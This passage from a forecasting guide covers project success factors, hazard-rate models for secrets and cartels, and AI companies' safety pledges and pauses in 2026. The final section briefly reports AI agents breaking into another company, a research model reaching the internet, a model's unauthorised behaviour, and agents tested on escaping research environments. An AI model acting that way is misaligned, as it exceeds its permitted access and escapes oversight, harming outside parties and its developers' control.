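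The repair of HealthCare.gov is more instructive than its failure. Most of the staff and code stayed the same, so the repair is the nearest thing in these cases to an experiment on the value of a single authority. In late October the White House put one official, Jeffrey Zients, in charge of the rescue and made one contractor responsible for coordinating the others. By the beginning of December the administration said the site was working for the great majority of users, and by the following April more than five million people had chosen plans through it. The change in authority may not explain all of the improvement, because other things changed too, including the arrival of many experienced engineers, and the obvious faults were perhaps the easiest to fix.

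### Which conditions separate the groups

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Normandy | Apollo | Warp Speed | Eagle Claw | HealthCare.gov at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurable end state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until delivery | Unclear on the ground | No |
| Spare resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too few helicopters | Money, but no time |
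| Rehearsal of the whole | One of two designs | Yes | Nearly | Vaccines yes, distribution no | No | No |
| Protection from rival demands | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Freedom to change the plan | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Only to call it off | Little |

Spare resources and rehearsal best distinguish the cases where large organisations carry out precise plans from those where they don't, though imperfectly. The Army dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test of its design, because the physicists trusted its gun mechanism. They tested the implosion design because they doubted it would work. Rehearsal matters most for the part of a plan that nobody has done before.

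A single authority is the next most useful feature for telling the groups apart. Protection from rivals is less useful, since Eagle Claw had plenty of it and still failed. The operation's secrecy kept out critics as well as rivals. If its planners had needed to convince a sceptic that eight helicopters were enough, they might have taken ten.

Every case in the table had a measurable end state, so the table can't show how much having one matters. The Congressional Research Service's comparison of Apollo with US energy research is more useful. From 1975 to 1980 the United States spent about $7 billion a year (in 2008 dollars) on energy research, the same as Apollo's annual average, but observers have generally judged the results less successful. Apollo had to land people on the Moon, whereas the energy programme had to find diverse energy sources, make them commercially viable and protect the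 environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Money alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The goal alone doesn't explain it either, because NASA was its own customer, while the new energy technologies needed private buyers, and oil prices had fallen sharply by 1986.

### Can an organisation avoid accidents altogether?

Scholars disagree about whether large organisations can avoid ever having a serious accident, which is different from getting one large plan to work. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. These are systems whose parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee (interactive complexity) and in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while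 a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. Together, these small faults partly melted the reactor core. Perrow thought safety devices could make matters worse, because each adds parts that can interact with the rest.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at Berkeley, studied organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. They called these high-reliability organisations. The organisations trained constantly, duplicated important checks and let people far down the hierarchy act on what they saw. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The carriers launched and recovered planes safely even though their crews were always changing.

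Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists, because the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to prevent an accident. He found many narrow escapes. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin made the wrong bell ring, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove on to the runway and flashed his lights to stop them. The alarm was itself a safety system, so the episode closely fits Perrow's argument.

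Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow more strongly. He added that officers and their services had reasons to play down mistakes, which kept others from learning from those mistakes. La Porte objected that Sagan had treated the two positions as rivals when they answered different questions. He also said that his own group had never promised perfect safety. The argument is hard to settle because in a near miss the first safeguard fails and a later one works, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

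A forecast depends heavily on the length of time the question covers. An operation that goes safely on 99.9% of days will almost certainly go safely tomorrow, but its chance of going ten years without a failure is 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 3%, if the days are independent. High-reliability research is a reason for confidence in what an experienced crew will do this week, but it provides little evidence about a new organisation attempting something once. Perrow's argument applies most strongly to promises that a complicated system will never fail.

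### Why famous successes mislead

People remember the Manhattan Project because it worked. They have mostly forgotten the urgent, well-funded programmes that failed, some of which may also have had excellent leaders. Suppose that 100 such programmes begin and 20 succeed, and that 16 of the successes and 48 of the failures each have a single leader. Programmes with a single leader then succeed 25% of the time (16 of 64), compared with 20% overall. Someone who reads only about the successes will see that 80% of them had a single leader and may conclude that this is why they succeeded.

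The two failures above reduce this bias but don't remove it, because people remember them for failing. Hindsight also affects the yes and no entries. If two more of the helicopters had kept flying, historians might now praise Eagle Claw for using so few resources.

### A checklist for adjusting the estimate

The conditions are easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. In the invented example, a single leader is 80/60, or 1.33, times as common among successes as among failures. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by 1.33 gives 0.33, which is a probability of 25%. The multipliers below are about that size. They are judgements based on the cases above, and nobody has measured them.

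| Condition | What to look for | If present | If absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurable end state | An outsider could tell on the day whether it had happened | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| One authority | A named person can settle disputes among all the units the plan needs | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Spare resources | The plan survives the loss of one component or one month | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Rehearsal | The same people have done the whole task, or its newest part, before | 1.3 | 0.7 |
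| Protection from rival demands | Staff and money cannot easily go to another project | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Freedom to change the plan | The person in charge can drop or replace methods without new approvals | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Three precautions keep the adjustment modest. The base rate already reflects any condition that most cases in the reference class share, so that condition's multiplier should be 1. The multiplier should also be 1 for any condition the forecaster knows nothing about. The conditions tend to occur together, since a leader with real authority can usually get spare staff too, so their combined effect should at most double or halve the odds, which would move a 50% estimate to 67% or 33%. Finally, the checklist should be used only to adjust a base rate, because a step-by-step estimate probably already includes problems such as the missing rehearsal and the busy lawyers.

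The forecast for the company's first safety report starts from the base rate of 65%. The deadline is clear (1.1), and the chief executive has put one person in charge of all three departments (1.2). The schedule has no slack (0.75), nobody there has produced such a report before (0.7), and the researchers are also preparing a new model (0.9). The person in charge may shorten the report or drop chapters (1.2). Multiplied together, these factors come to 0.75, which lowers the odds from 1.86 to 1.39 and the probability from 65% to 58%.

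The last multiplier applies only if a shortened report would count. If the question requires the full report, the multiplier should be below 1, because the person in charge can drop chapters.

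## Estimating how long a secret plan or a cartel can last

Ukraine's drone operation depended on keeping eighteen months of preparation secret from Russia. A secret plan can fail on any day before it is complete, even if every step so far has gone well. Forecasters describe this risk with a hazard rate, which is the chance, per unit of time, that something that has lasted so far will end. The same arithmetic applies to a cartel, a group of competing firms that agree, usually in secret, on prices or on how much each will sell.

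### A constant risk of exposure

If the hazard rate h stays constant, the chance that a secret comes out by time t is

1 − exp(−ht)

where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. With h at 0.1 a year, the chance is 39% after five years and 63% after ten. The average secret of this kind lasts 1/h, or ten years, but half of them are out within seven, because a few very long-lived ones pull up the average. When a secret can come out in several ways, the rates add. Insiders who talk at a rate of 0.04 a year and outsiders who find out at a rate of 0.06 give a total of 0.1.

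If some secrets are better kept than others, a forecaster should expect a secret that has already lasted ten years to last longer from now on than a new one, whereas a single constant hazard rate implies that both are equally safe. Suppose half of all secrets have a hazard rate of 0.02 a year and the other half 0.2, so the average is 0.11. After ten years, 82% of the better-kept secrets survive but only 14% of the others, and the average rate among the survivors has fallen to about 0.05.

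### Grimes's model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, made the hazard rate depend on the number of people who know. If N people know, and each has a chance p of giving the secret away in a given year, his rate is

h = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is close to pN when pN is small. The model assumes that the participants try to keep the secret, that they leak independently of one another, and that a single leak is enough to expose them. It ignores discovery by outsiders.

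Grimes estimated p from three scandals. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the US National Security Agency's programme for collecting internet users' data. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had left Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis long after doctors knew that penicillin would cure it. In the 1990s Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time each secret came out. For PRISM, which was exposed after six years, this gives a hazard rate of 0.69/6, or about 0.12 a year. He divided this by the agency's 30,000 staff to get p.

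| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The next table shows the chance of exposure at the lowest and highest of these rates for groups that stay at 1,000 or 10,000 people.

| People who know | Leaks per million per year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
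| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4.09 | 0.4% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 4.09 | 4% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 245 | 20% | 66% | 89% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 245 | 60% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The estimated chance that a secret shared by 1,000 people is exposed within ten years is 4% or 89%, depending on which scandal supplies the leak rate. Grimes preferred the low rate, to be generous to the conspirators, and still concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. His figures don't support this, because at the low rate the secret would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. He reached his conclusion partly by calculating how many people could share a secret for ten years with a risk of exposure below 5%, which is 1,257, but most conspirators would gladly accept a 5% risk.

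The formula also overstates how long very large conspiracies can last, because it treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the expected number of leaks. This means h can never exceed 1 a year, so no conspiracy, however large, can reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied nearly the same leak rate week by week and found that a plot involving 2.1 million telecoms employees would reach 95% in 20 weeks. Counting by the year would have given three years. Setting h equal to pN avoids the problem.

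The published correction concerns a different error. The original paper also considered groups that shrink as members die or leave, and its curves for these showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. A reader, nmrqip (2016), compared this to dead patients coming back to life in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes had multiplied the length of the period by the hazard rate at its end, when few participants were left. His *Correction* (2016) instead adds up the changing rate over time. In one of his examples, 5,000 people know at first and the number halves every ten years. The chance of exposure peaked at 12% under the original equation but rises towards 30% under the corrected one. The results for groups of constant size, including the table above, did not change.

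### How many really know, and who believes them

The leak rates are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. A single exposure after six years is unsurprising if the leak rate is 0.1 a year, but it is also compatible with much lower and higher rates. At a rate just below 0.01, a secret would come out within six years about one time in twenty, and at 0.5 it would last longer than six years about as often. Grimes also used only exposed secrets, which makes the estimated rate too high, and nobody can count the secrets that never came out. He acknowledged this, but thought that his generous estimates of how many people knew each secret more than made up for it.

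Hagen (2022) mainly criticises those headcounts in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*. Few of the NSA's 30,000 employees can have known what PRISM did. Grimes likewise assumed that a faked Moon landing would have needed all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, whereas Hagen suggests that a few hundred might have been able to reveal it. At the low leak rate, a plot known to 300 people would have a 6% chance of being exposed within 50 years.

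But the same objection raises the estimated leak rate. If only 300 people at the NSA understood PRISM, each was a hundred times more likely to reveal it than Grimes estimated. At that rate, a group of 300 people hiding a faked Moon landing would almost certainly have been found out within 50 years. Forecasters who use the model should count participants the same way in the old cases and the new one, because counting whole institutions in one and only informed insiders in the other can greatly distort the result.

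Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Whitehurst, for example, exposed fraud he had taken no part in. If so, the relevant number is the number of people close enough to notice something wrong, which may be larger or smaller than the number who took part.

A leak may also have no effect. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden produced documents seven years later. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, and a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial denouncing it to two national newspapers, without result. If only one leak in five comes with convincing proof, the hazard rate for public exposure is a fifth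 of the rate of leaks.

A secret plan can succeed even if it is later exposed. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. The Allies had to hide where they would land in France until 6 June 1944, then keep the Germans uncertain about their plans for a few weeks. By the time the plan became public, it had worked.

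### Secrets that lasted

During the Second World War, about 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain read German ciphers, or at its outstations. The British public learnt little about it until a former intelligence officer published a book in 1974. At the low leak rate, a secret shared by 10,000 people has about a 31% chance of lasting the 29 years from the end of the war to the book. At the high rate, the chance is practically zero. Bletchley is therefore good evidence that a rate as high as the FBI's does not apply everywhere.

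The Soviet Union built up a large biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Much of it operated under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s, which by later accounts employed about 30,000 people. Western governments had suspicions but no well-placed witness until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. At the low leak rate, 30,000 people have about a 16% chance of keeping a secret for 16 years.

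Both organisations limited what each member knew. At Bletchley, people worked in separate huts and sections and did not discuss their work with outsiders or one another. Biopreparat gave its staff cover stories about vaccines and defensive research. If only one in ten of its 30,000 employees knew enough to expose the programme, the chance of keeping it secret for 16 years rises from 16% to 82%. If fear of punishment also halved the leak rate, the chance rises to 91%.

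British staff had signed the Official Secrets Act and risked prison if they talked, but loyalty probably did as much to keep them quiet, and few had anything to gain by talking. Soviet scientists risked execution for treason if they talked, and they seldom met foreigners. Pasechnik defected during a business trip to France.

The Soviet programme also survived an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

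These two secrets are famous because they lasted, so they bias estimates in the opposite direction from Grimes's three scandals. The five cases show that leak rates vary enormously, and that dividing knowledge of a secret among participants is one of the most effective ways to lower the risk of a leak.

The Manhattan Project shows that a secret can be kept from one audience but not another. Most of its workers did not know they were building a bomb, and the public did not find out until the attack on Hiroshima. But the Los Alamos physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed details of the implosion design to the Soviet Union, and Stalin already knew about the project when President Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, also gave deciphered messages to Soviet intelligence. A spy's employer usually has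 good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of public leaks doesn't show that a rival is ignorant. Before estimating a hazard rate, a forecaster should decide whose discovery of the secret matters.

### Why each cartel member wants to cheat

A cartel has to hide from the authorities and stop its members from breaking their agreement. Suppose n equal firms agree on a high price and share the profit. Any one of them can charge slightly less, take most of the customers, and earn nearly the whole industry's profit until the others notice. If the firms compete only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma and will all cheat.

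Firms that expect to keep meeting have a reason to hold back. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a review of research on cartels, set out the usual comparison between one period of cheating and a share of all future profits. It is easy to extend to cheating that takes longer to detect. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit due next month, and k the number of months before the others notice and cut their prices until nobody earns anything. Keeping to the agreement pays if

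δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For five firms, the right-hand side is 0.8. If δ is 0.97, below 1 because the firms are impatient and the cartel might end anyway, cheating is unprofitable if the others notice within seven months but profitable if they take eight. With ten firms, the others must notice within three months, which is one reason large cartels are harder to sustain. Better monitoring can therefore hold a cartel together without harsher punishment.

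A price war to punish cheating hurts every member of a cartel, and it can start by mistake because a firm that loses sales may not be able to tell whether a partner has cheated or customers are buying less. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. About a third had arranged for members who sold too much to compensate those who sold too little, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, but the retaliation may not have been the cause, since a cartel with many cheats has more occasion to retaliate.

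In their earlier review, Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors entering the market and members' failure to agree on how to adjust to changing conditions ended cartels more often than cheating did.

### The lysine cartel

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed. In the early 1990s five companies made most of the world's supply: Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) in the United States, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko in Japan, and Sewon and Cheil in South Korea. ADM opened a very large plant in 1991, and prices collapsed. In 1992 executives met in Mexico City and agreed to raise prices.

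The companies had agreed on prices but not on how much each could sell, and prices fell again in 1993. At further meetings, they negotiated a quota for each producer. They reported their monthly sales to an Ajinomoto executive, who compiled the figures. They also agreed that a company that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year would buy lysine from one that had sold less. A company with a quota of 60,000 tonnes that sold 65,000 might have to buy 5,000 tonnes from its rivals, so it had little reason to oversell. To explain why they kept meeting, the companies set up a working group within a European trade association.

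Other cartels checked for cheating in different ways. *Determinants of International Cartel Duration and the Role of Cartel Organization* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes how the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche checked on its Japanese partner in the vitamin B2 cartel by reading Japan's export statistics, since no other member produced the vitamin there. More than 80% of the cartels in the paper's sample divided up territories or customers, which makes cheating easier to see. Ten of the twelve cartels with more than ten members relied on a trade association.

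The lysine companies were fairly good at preventing cheating among themselves, but Mark Whitacre, an executive at ADM, told the FBI about the price-fixing in late 1992, while agents were investigating something else at the company. He then secretly recorded meetings for more than two years, and the FBI raided ADM in June 1995. Even if 50 people had known about the cartel, Grimes's highest leak rate would imply only about a 4% chance of exposure over three years. When so few people are involved, a forecaster can learn much more from their individual circumstances than from an average leak rate.

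### How long cartels last

The 2006 review by Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average across many studies. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted decades. The international cartels in their working paper of the same year lasted 7.5 years on average, with a median of six. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* gives an average of eight years for Levenstein and Suslow's later sample.

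An average cartel duration of 7.5 years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.13 a year. At that rate, 23% of cartels would end within two years, but fewer than 10% of those in the working paper did. The paper may be missing short-lived cartels that collapsed before any prosecutor noticed them.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used the durations of cartels prosecuted by the US Department of Justice to estimate that the authorities had at most a 13 to 17% chance of catching a given cartel in any one year. Later authors often left out "at most" and treated about 15% as the yearly chance of getting caught.

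Joseph Harrington had made this mistake himself, as he and Yanhao Wei admit. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* (2017), explain that durations reveal how often cartels end but not why. If a cartel has a chance c of collapsing in a year and a chance q of discovery, the chance that it ends is

1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)

The durations of discovered cartels aren't enough to estimate how many others escape discovery. A 15% yearly chance of ending could come entirely from discovery, or from a 5% chance of discovery and a 10.5% chance of collapse. If a cartel that has just collapsed is as likely to be found as an active one, a third of all cartels are eventually discovered in the second case. If the chance of discovery is 1% and the total chance of ending is still 15%, only one in fifteen is. The durations of discovered cartels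 would follow the same pattern in all three cases.

Recorded cartel durations can be biased in either direction. Cartels that are easy to discover have short lives and are over-represented in court records, which makes the average cartel look shorter-lived than it is. Cartels that collapse easily also have short lives, but they often disappear before anyone finds them, which makes the average cartel look longer-lived. After allowing for both effects, Harrington and Wei estimated that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered, or both. This is a reasonable prior for a cartel that a forecaster knows exists, and it implies a 61% chance that the cartel collapses or is discovered within five years.

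The forecaster might raise the 17% for a cartel operating today. Levenstein and Suslow (2010) found that cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, when authorities began to pursue international cartels more aggressively. Authorities also offer leniency to the first member that confesses, so a firm that expects a partner to confess has a reason to confess first. In theory, leniency can also strengthen a cartel, because members can threaten to report anyone who cheats.

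### Testing a claim of hidden coordination

If someone claims that five AI companies have secretly agreed to leave unflattering test results out of their safety reports, a forecaster should first ask how many people would have to know. Two executives at each company could make the agreement, so the minimum is ten. But the researchers who ran the tests, who could number several hundred, would notice that their results were missing. They could reveal the omissions even if they didn't know about the agreement.

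The forecaster should then ask how long the secret must last. This one would have to last for as long as the companies publish reports, while employees leave for rivals, quarrel with their managers and give evidence in lawsuits. A single omission before an important product launch would have to stay secret for only a few weeks. Open agreements, such as a public commitment by AI companies to slow down together, do not need secrecy, although members still have to check that the others are complying.

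How long a secret lasts depends as much on what each participant would gain by talking as on how many people know. A researcher with strong views on safety might welcome the chance to expose the agreement, particularly after moving to another job. A company that confessed first might escape a fine. If the people who know are well paid, share the same aims and could go to prison for talking, the leak rate should be lower.

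The forecaster should also ask whether the companies would behave the same way without an agreement. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road often charge the same price even if their owners have never spoken, because each can see the other's sign and knows that its rival would match any cut within the hour. In their working paper, Levenstein and Suslow suggest that firms in highly concentrated industries may be able to avoid competing without colluding. Similarly, each AI company may leave out bad results on its own lawyers' advice, or because it has seen a rival do so without penalty.

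Similar reports are therefore weak evidence of an agreement. Records of meetings, exchanges of unpublished drafts or payments between the companies would be much stronger evidence, because firms acting separately would have little reason for such dealings. A decision that would be against a company's interests unless the others had promised to do the same would also be much stronger evidence. If the forecaster finds no such evidence and shared incentives are a sufficient explanation, a hazard rate is the wrong tool for predicting when the omissions will end, because there is no secret agreement for a whistleblower to expose. The companies will probably keep leaving results out until a law, a customer or a competitor gives them a reason to stop.

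## Forecasting AI companies from their pledges and past conduct

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, often say what they will do about safety. Most of these statements are voluntary commitments, meaning public pledges with no legal penalty for breaking them. Their record of keeping these pledges goes back only to 2023 and is uneven. Companies have done fairly well at publishing documents and running tests. The leading ones have weakened or withdrawn their promises to stop work unilaterally, though two of them did stop some work in the second half of 2026.

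### Promises to publish and test

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to report publicly on what the models can and can't do, and to protect the models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

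*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own published documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On the three indicators for protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored nothing.

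A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it scored zero, so the 53% measures only the compliance that companies had publicly demonstrated by that date. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. If companies had in fact complied on a third of the missing points, the true average would be about 69%. The score for securing model weights is probably the most misleading, because companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. The study also can't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. A company that was already paying outsiders to report bugs in 2022 would have earned that point without the pledge.

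The average combines two groups with very different scores. The top six places went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%, so the other ten companies must have averaged no more than about 47%. A forecaster asked about one of the six should start well above 53%.

In the second set of pledges, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined in the meantime. The frameworks were to set out which risks the companies would consider intolerable and what they would do as their models approached them. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, or 60% of the 20 signatories, including a draft from xAI. Two of the other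 eight signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still lacked a full framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A company that misses the deadline for a document may still take a long time to finish it, as happened with the building projects in Ghana.

### Promises to stop

The hardest promise in these frameworks was to pause development, or hold back a model, if the necessary safeguards were not ready. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on AI, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to do this unilaterally. Its seven reviewers also graded the companies, and the best grade was a C+, but the grades measure how adequate the reviewers found each company's practices, not whether the company kept its promises. The changes to the pledges are better evidence than the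 grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all linked their safety commitments to what competitors do. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends its safeguards to the whole industry, since one company's precautions protect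 society only if the others take similar ones.

The argument is coherent, because a company that pauses alone while its rivals carry on loses a lot and may reduce the danger very little. But this was just as true when the companies made the pledges. Since then their models have come much closer to the thresholds at which the pledges would have applied, so keeping the pledges would now require some sacrifice. A forecaster should expect companies to reconsider a promise of this kind as the sacrifice grows.

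All four leading companies retreated from their promises within about three years. Laplace's rule gives an 83% chance that a fifth would do the same. But the companies watch one another closely, so the four changes may provide no more evidence than one independent case, which would lower the estimate to 67%. The companies also changed their promises in published documents instead of openly defying them. To forecast whether a company will violate its safety framework, a forecaster should therefore first estimate whether the framework will still contain the promise.

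### Pauses that did happen

A company may pause even when no binding promise requires it to. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) retells Bloomberg's account of an early example. In February 2025, shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to be released, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the team had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late.

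The stoppages of late 2026 were larger. In the table, pre-training is the long first stage of training, and reinforcement learning is a later stage in which a model gets rewards for good results.

| Company and date | What stopped | Stated reason | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Its agents had broken into another company | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
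| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | No end date announced with the decision |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pre-training for its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks |

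OpenAI's own post, *Path to Astra* (2026), gives the dates of the August pause. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the largest run restarted. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes the next pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It did not announce the resumption until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A forecaster who relied on the news in mid-October would have thought training was still paused.

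In the third decision, OpenAI delayed the release of a model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and says that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. A company can delay a release and continue its research, and the delayed model may still help its staff.

Anthropic's delay is harder to date. Amodei announced on 30 November that pre-training would start in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. But in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The two are probably the same delay, in which case the decision was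 at least five weeks old when Amodei announced it. The title of NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* is misleading, since the filing described a postponed start, not an interruption.

In all four cases the company chose when to stop and has chosen, or will choose, when to start again. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November schedule or will see the day training begins, so outsiders cannot check either date. Its author still believes that some part of the schedule did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The clearest case of an imposed stop came in June, when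 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its release.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is unclear whether investors agreed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show how investors viewed the delay.

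Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more on 9 November. Its decision to withhold Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, is a better example of a sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. He made that estimate himself, after the fact, but four months without general release is a long time for a company that sells access to its best model.

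Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much the new steps would slow AI development. His group, the AI Futures Project, models how AI might speed up AI research. In the model, delaying one pre-training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the research continues. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. The exact figure deserves little confidence, because the group favours a much longer slowdown and its model depends on contested assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself. The reasoning is still sound, because a company that delays one activity by six weeks can continue its other work and so loses less than six weeks overall.

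Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, its staff will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although they may use it for safety and security work. In Lifland's forecasting model, keeping this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The estimated effect is larger than that of the six-week delay, which happens only once, because the 14-day wait recurs with every new model. But Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

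These cases suggest that another stoppage is likely soon but will probably be short. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the four stoppages in the table in about four months, or one a month. At a constant rate, the chance of another within three months would be 1 − exp(−3), or 95%. But the stoppages clustered after a serious incident, so 80% seems more sensible. None of the three training pauses had a stated length of more than six weeks. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next one will last longer than three months, and pressure from rivals is a reason to go lower.

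### Steps for one company and steps for several

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps for slowing AI development. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. It also reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

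| Step | Who has to act | Position at the start of December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | One company | Anthropic has begun and OpenAI has promised to |
| A delayed training run, a waiting period, more safety staff | One company | Anthropic has announced all three |
| Common limits on the pace of development | Rival companies, probably with government permission | Proposed |
| International limits | Governments, including those of the United States and China | Proposed |

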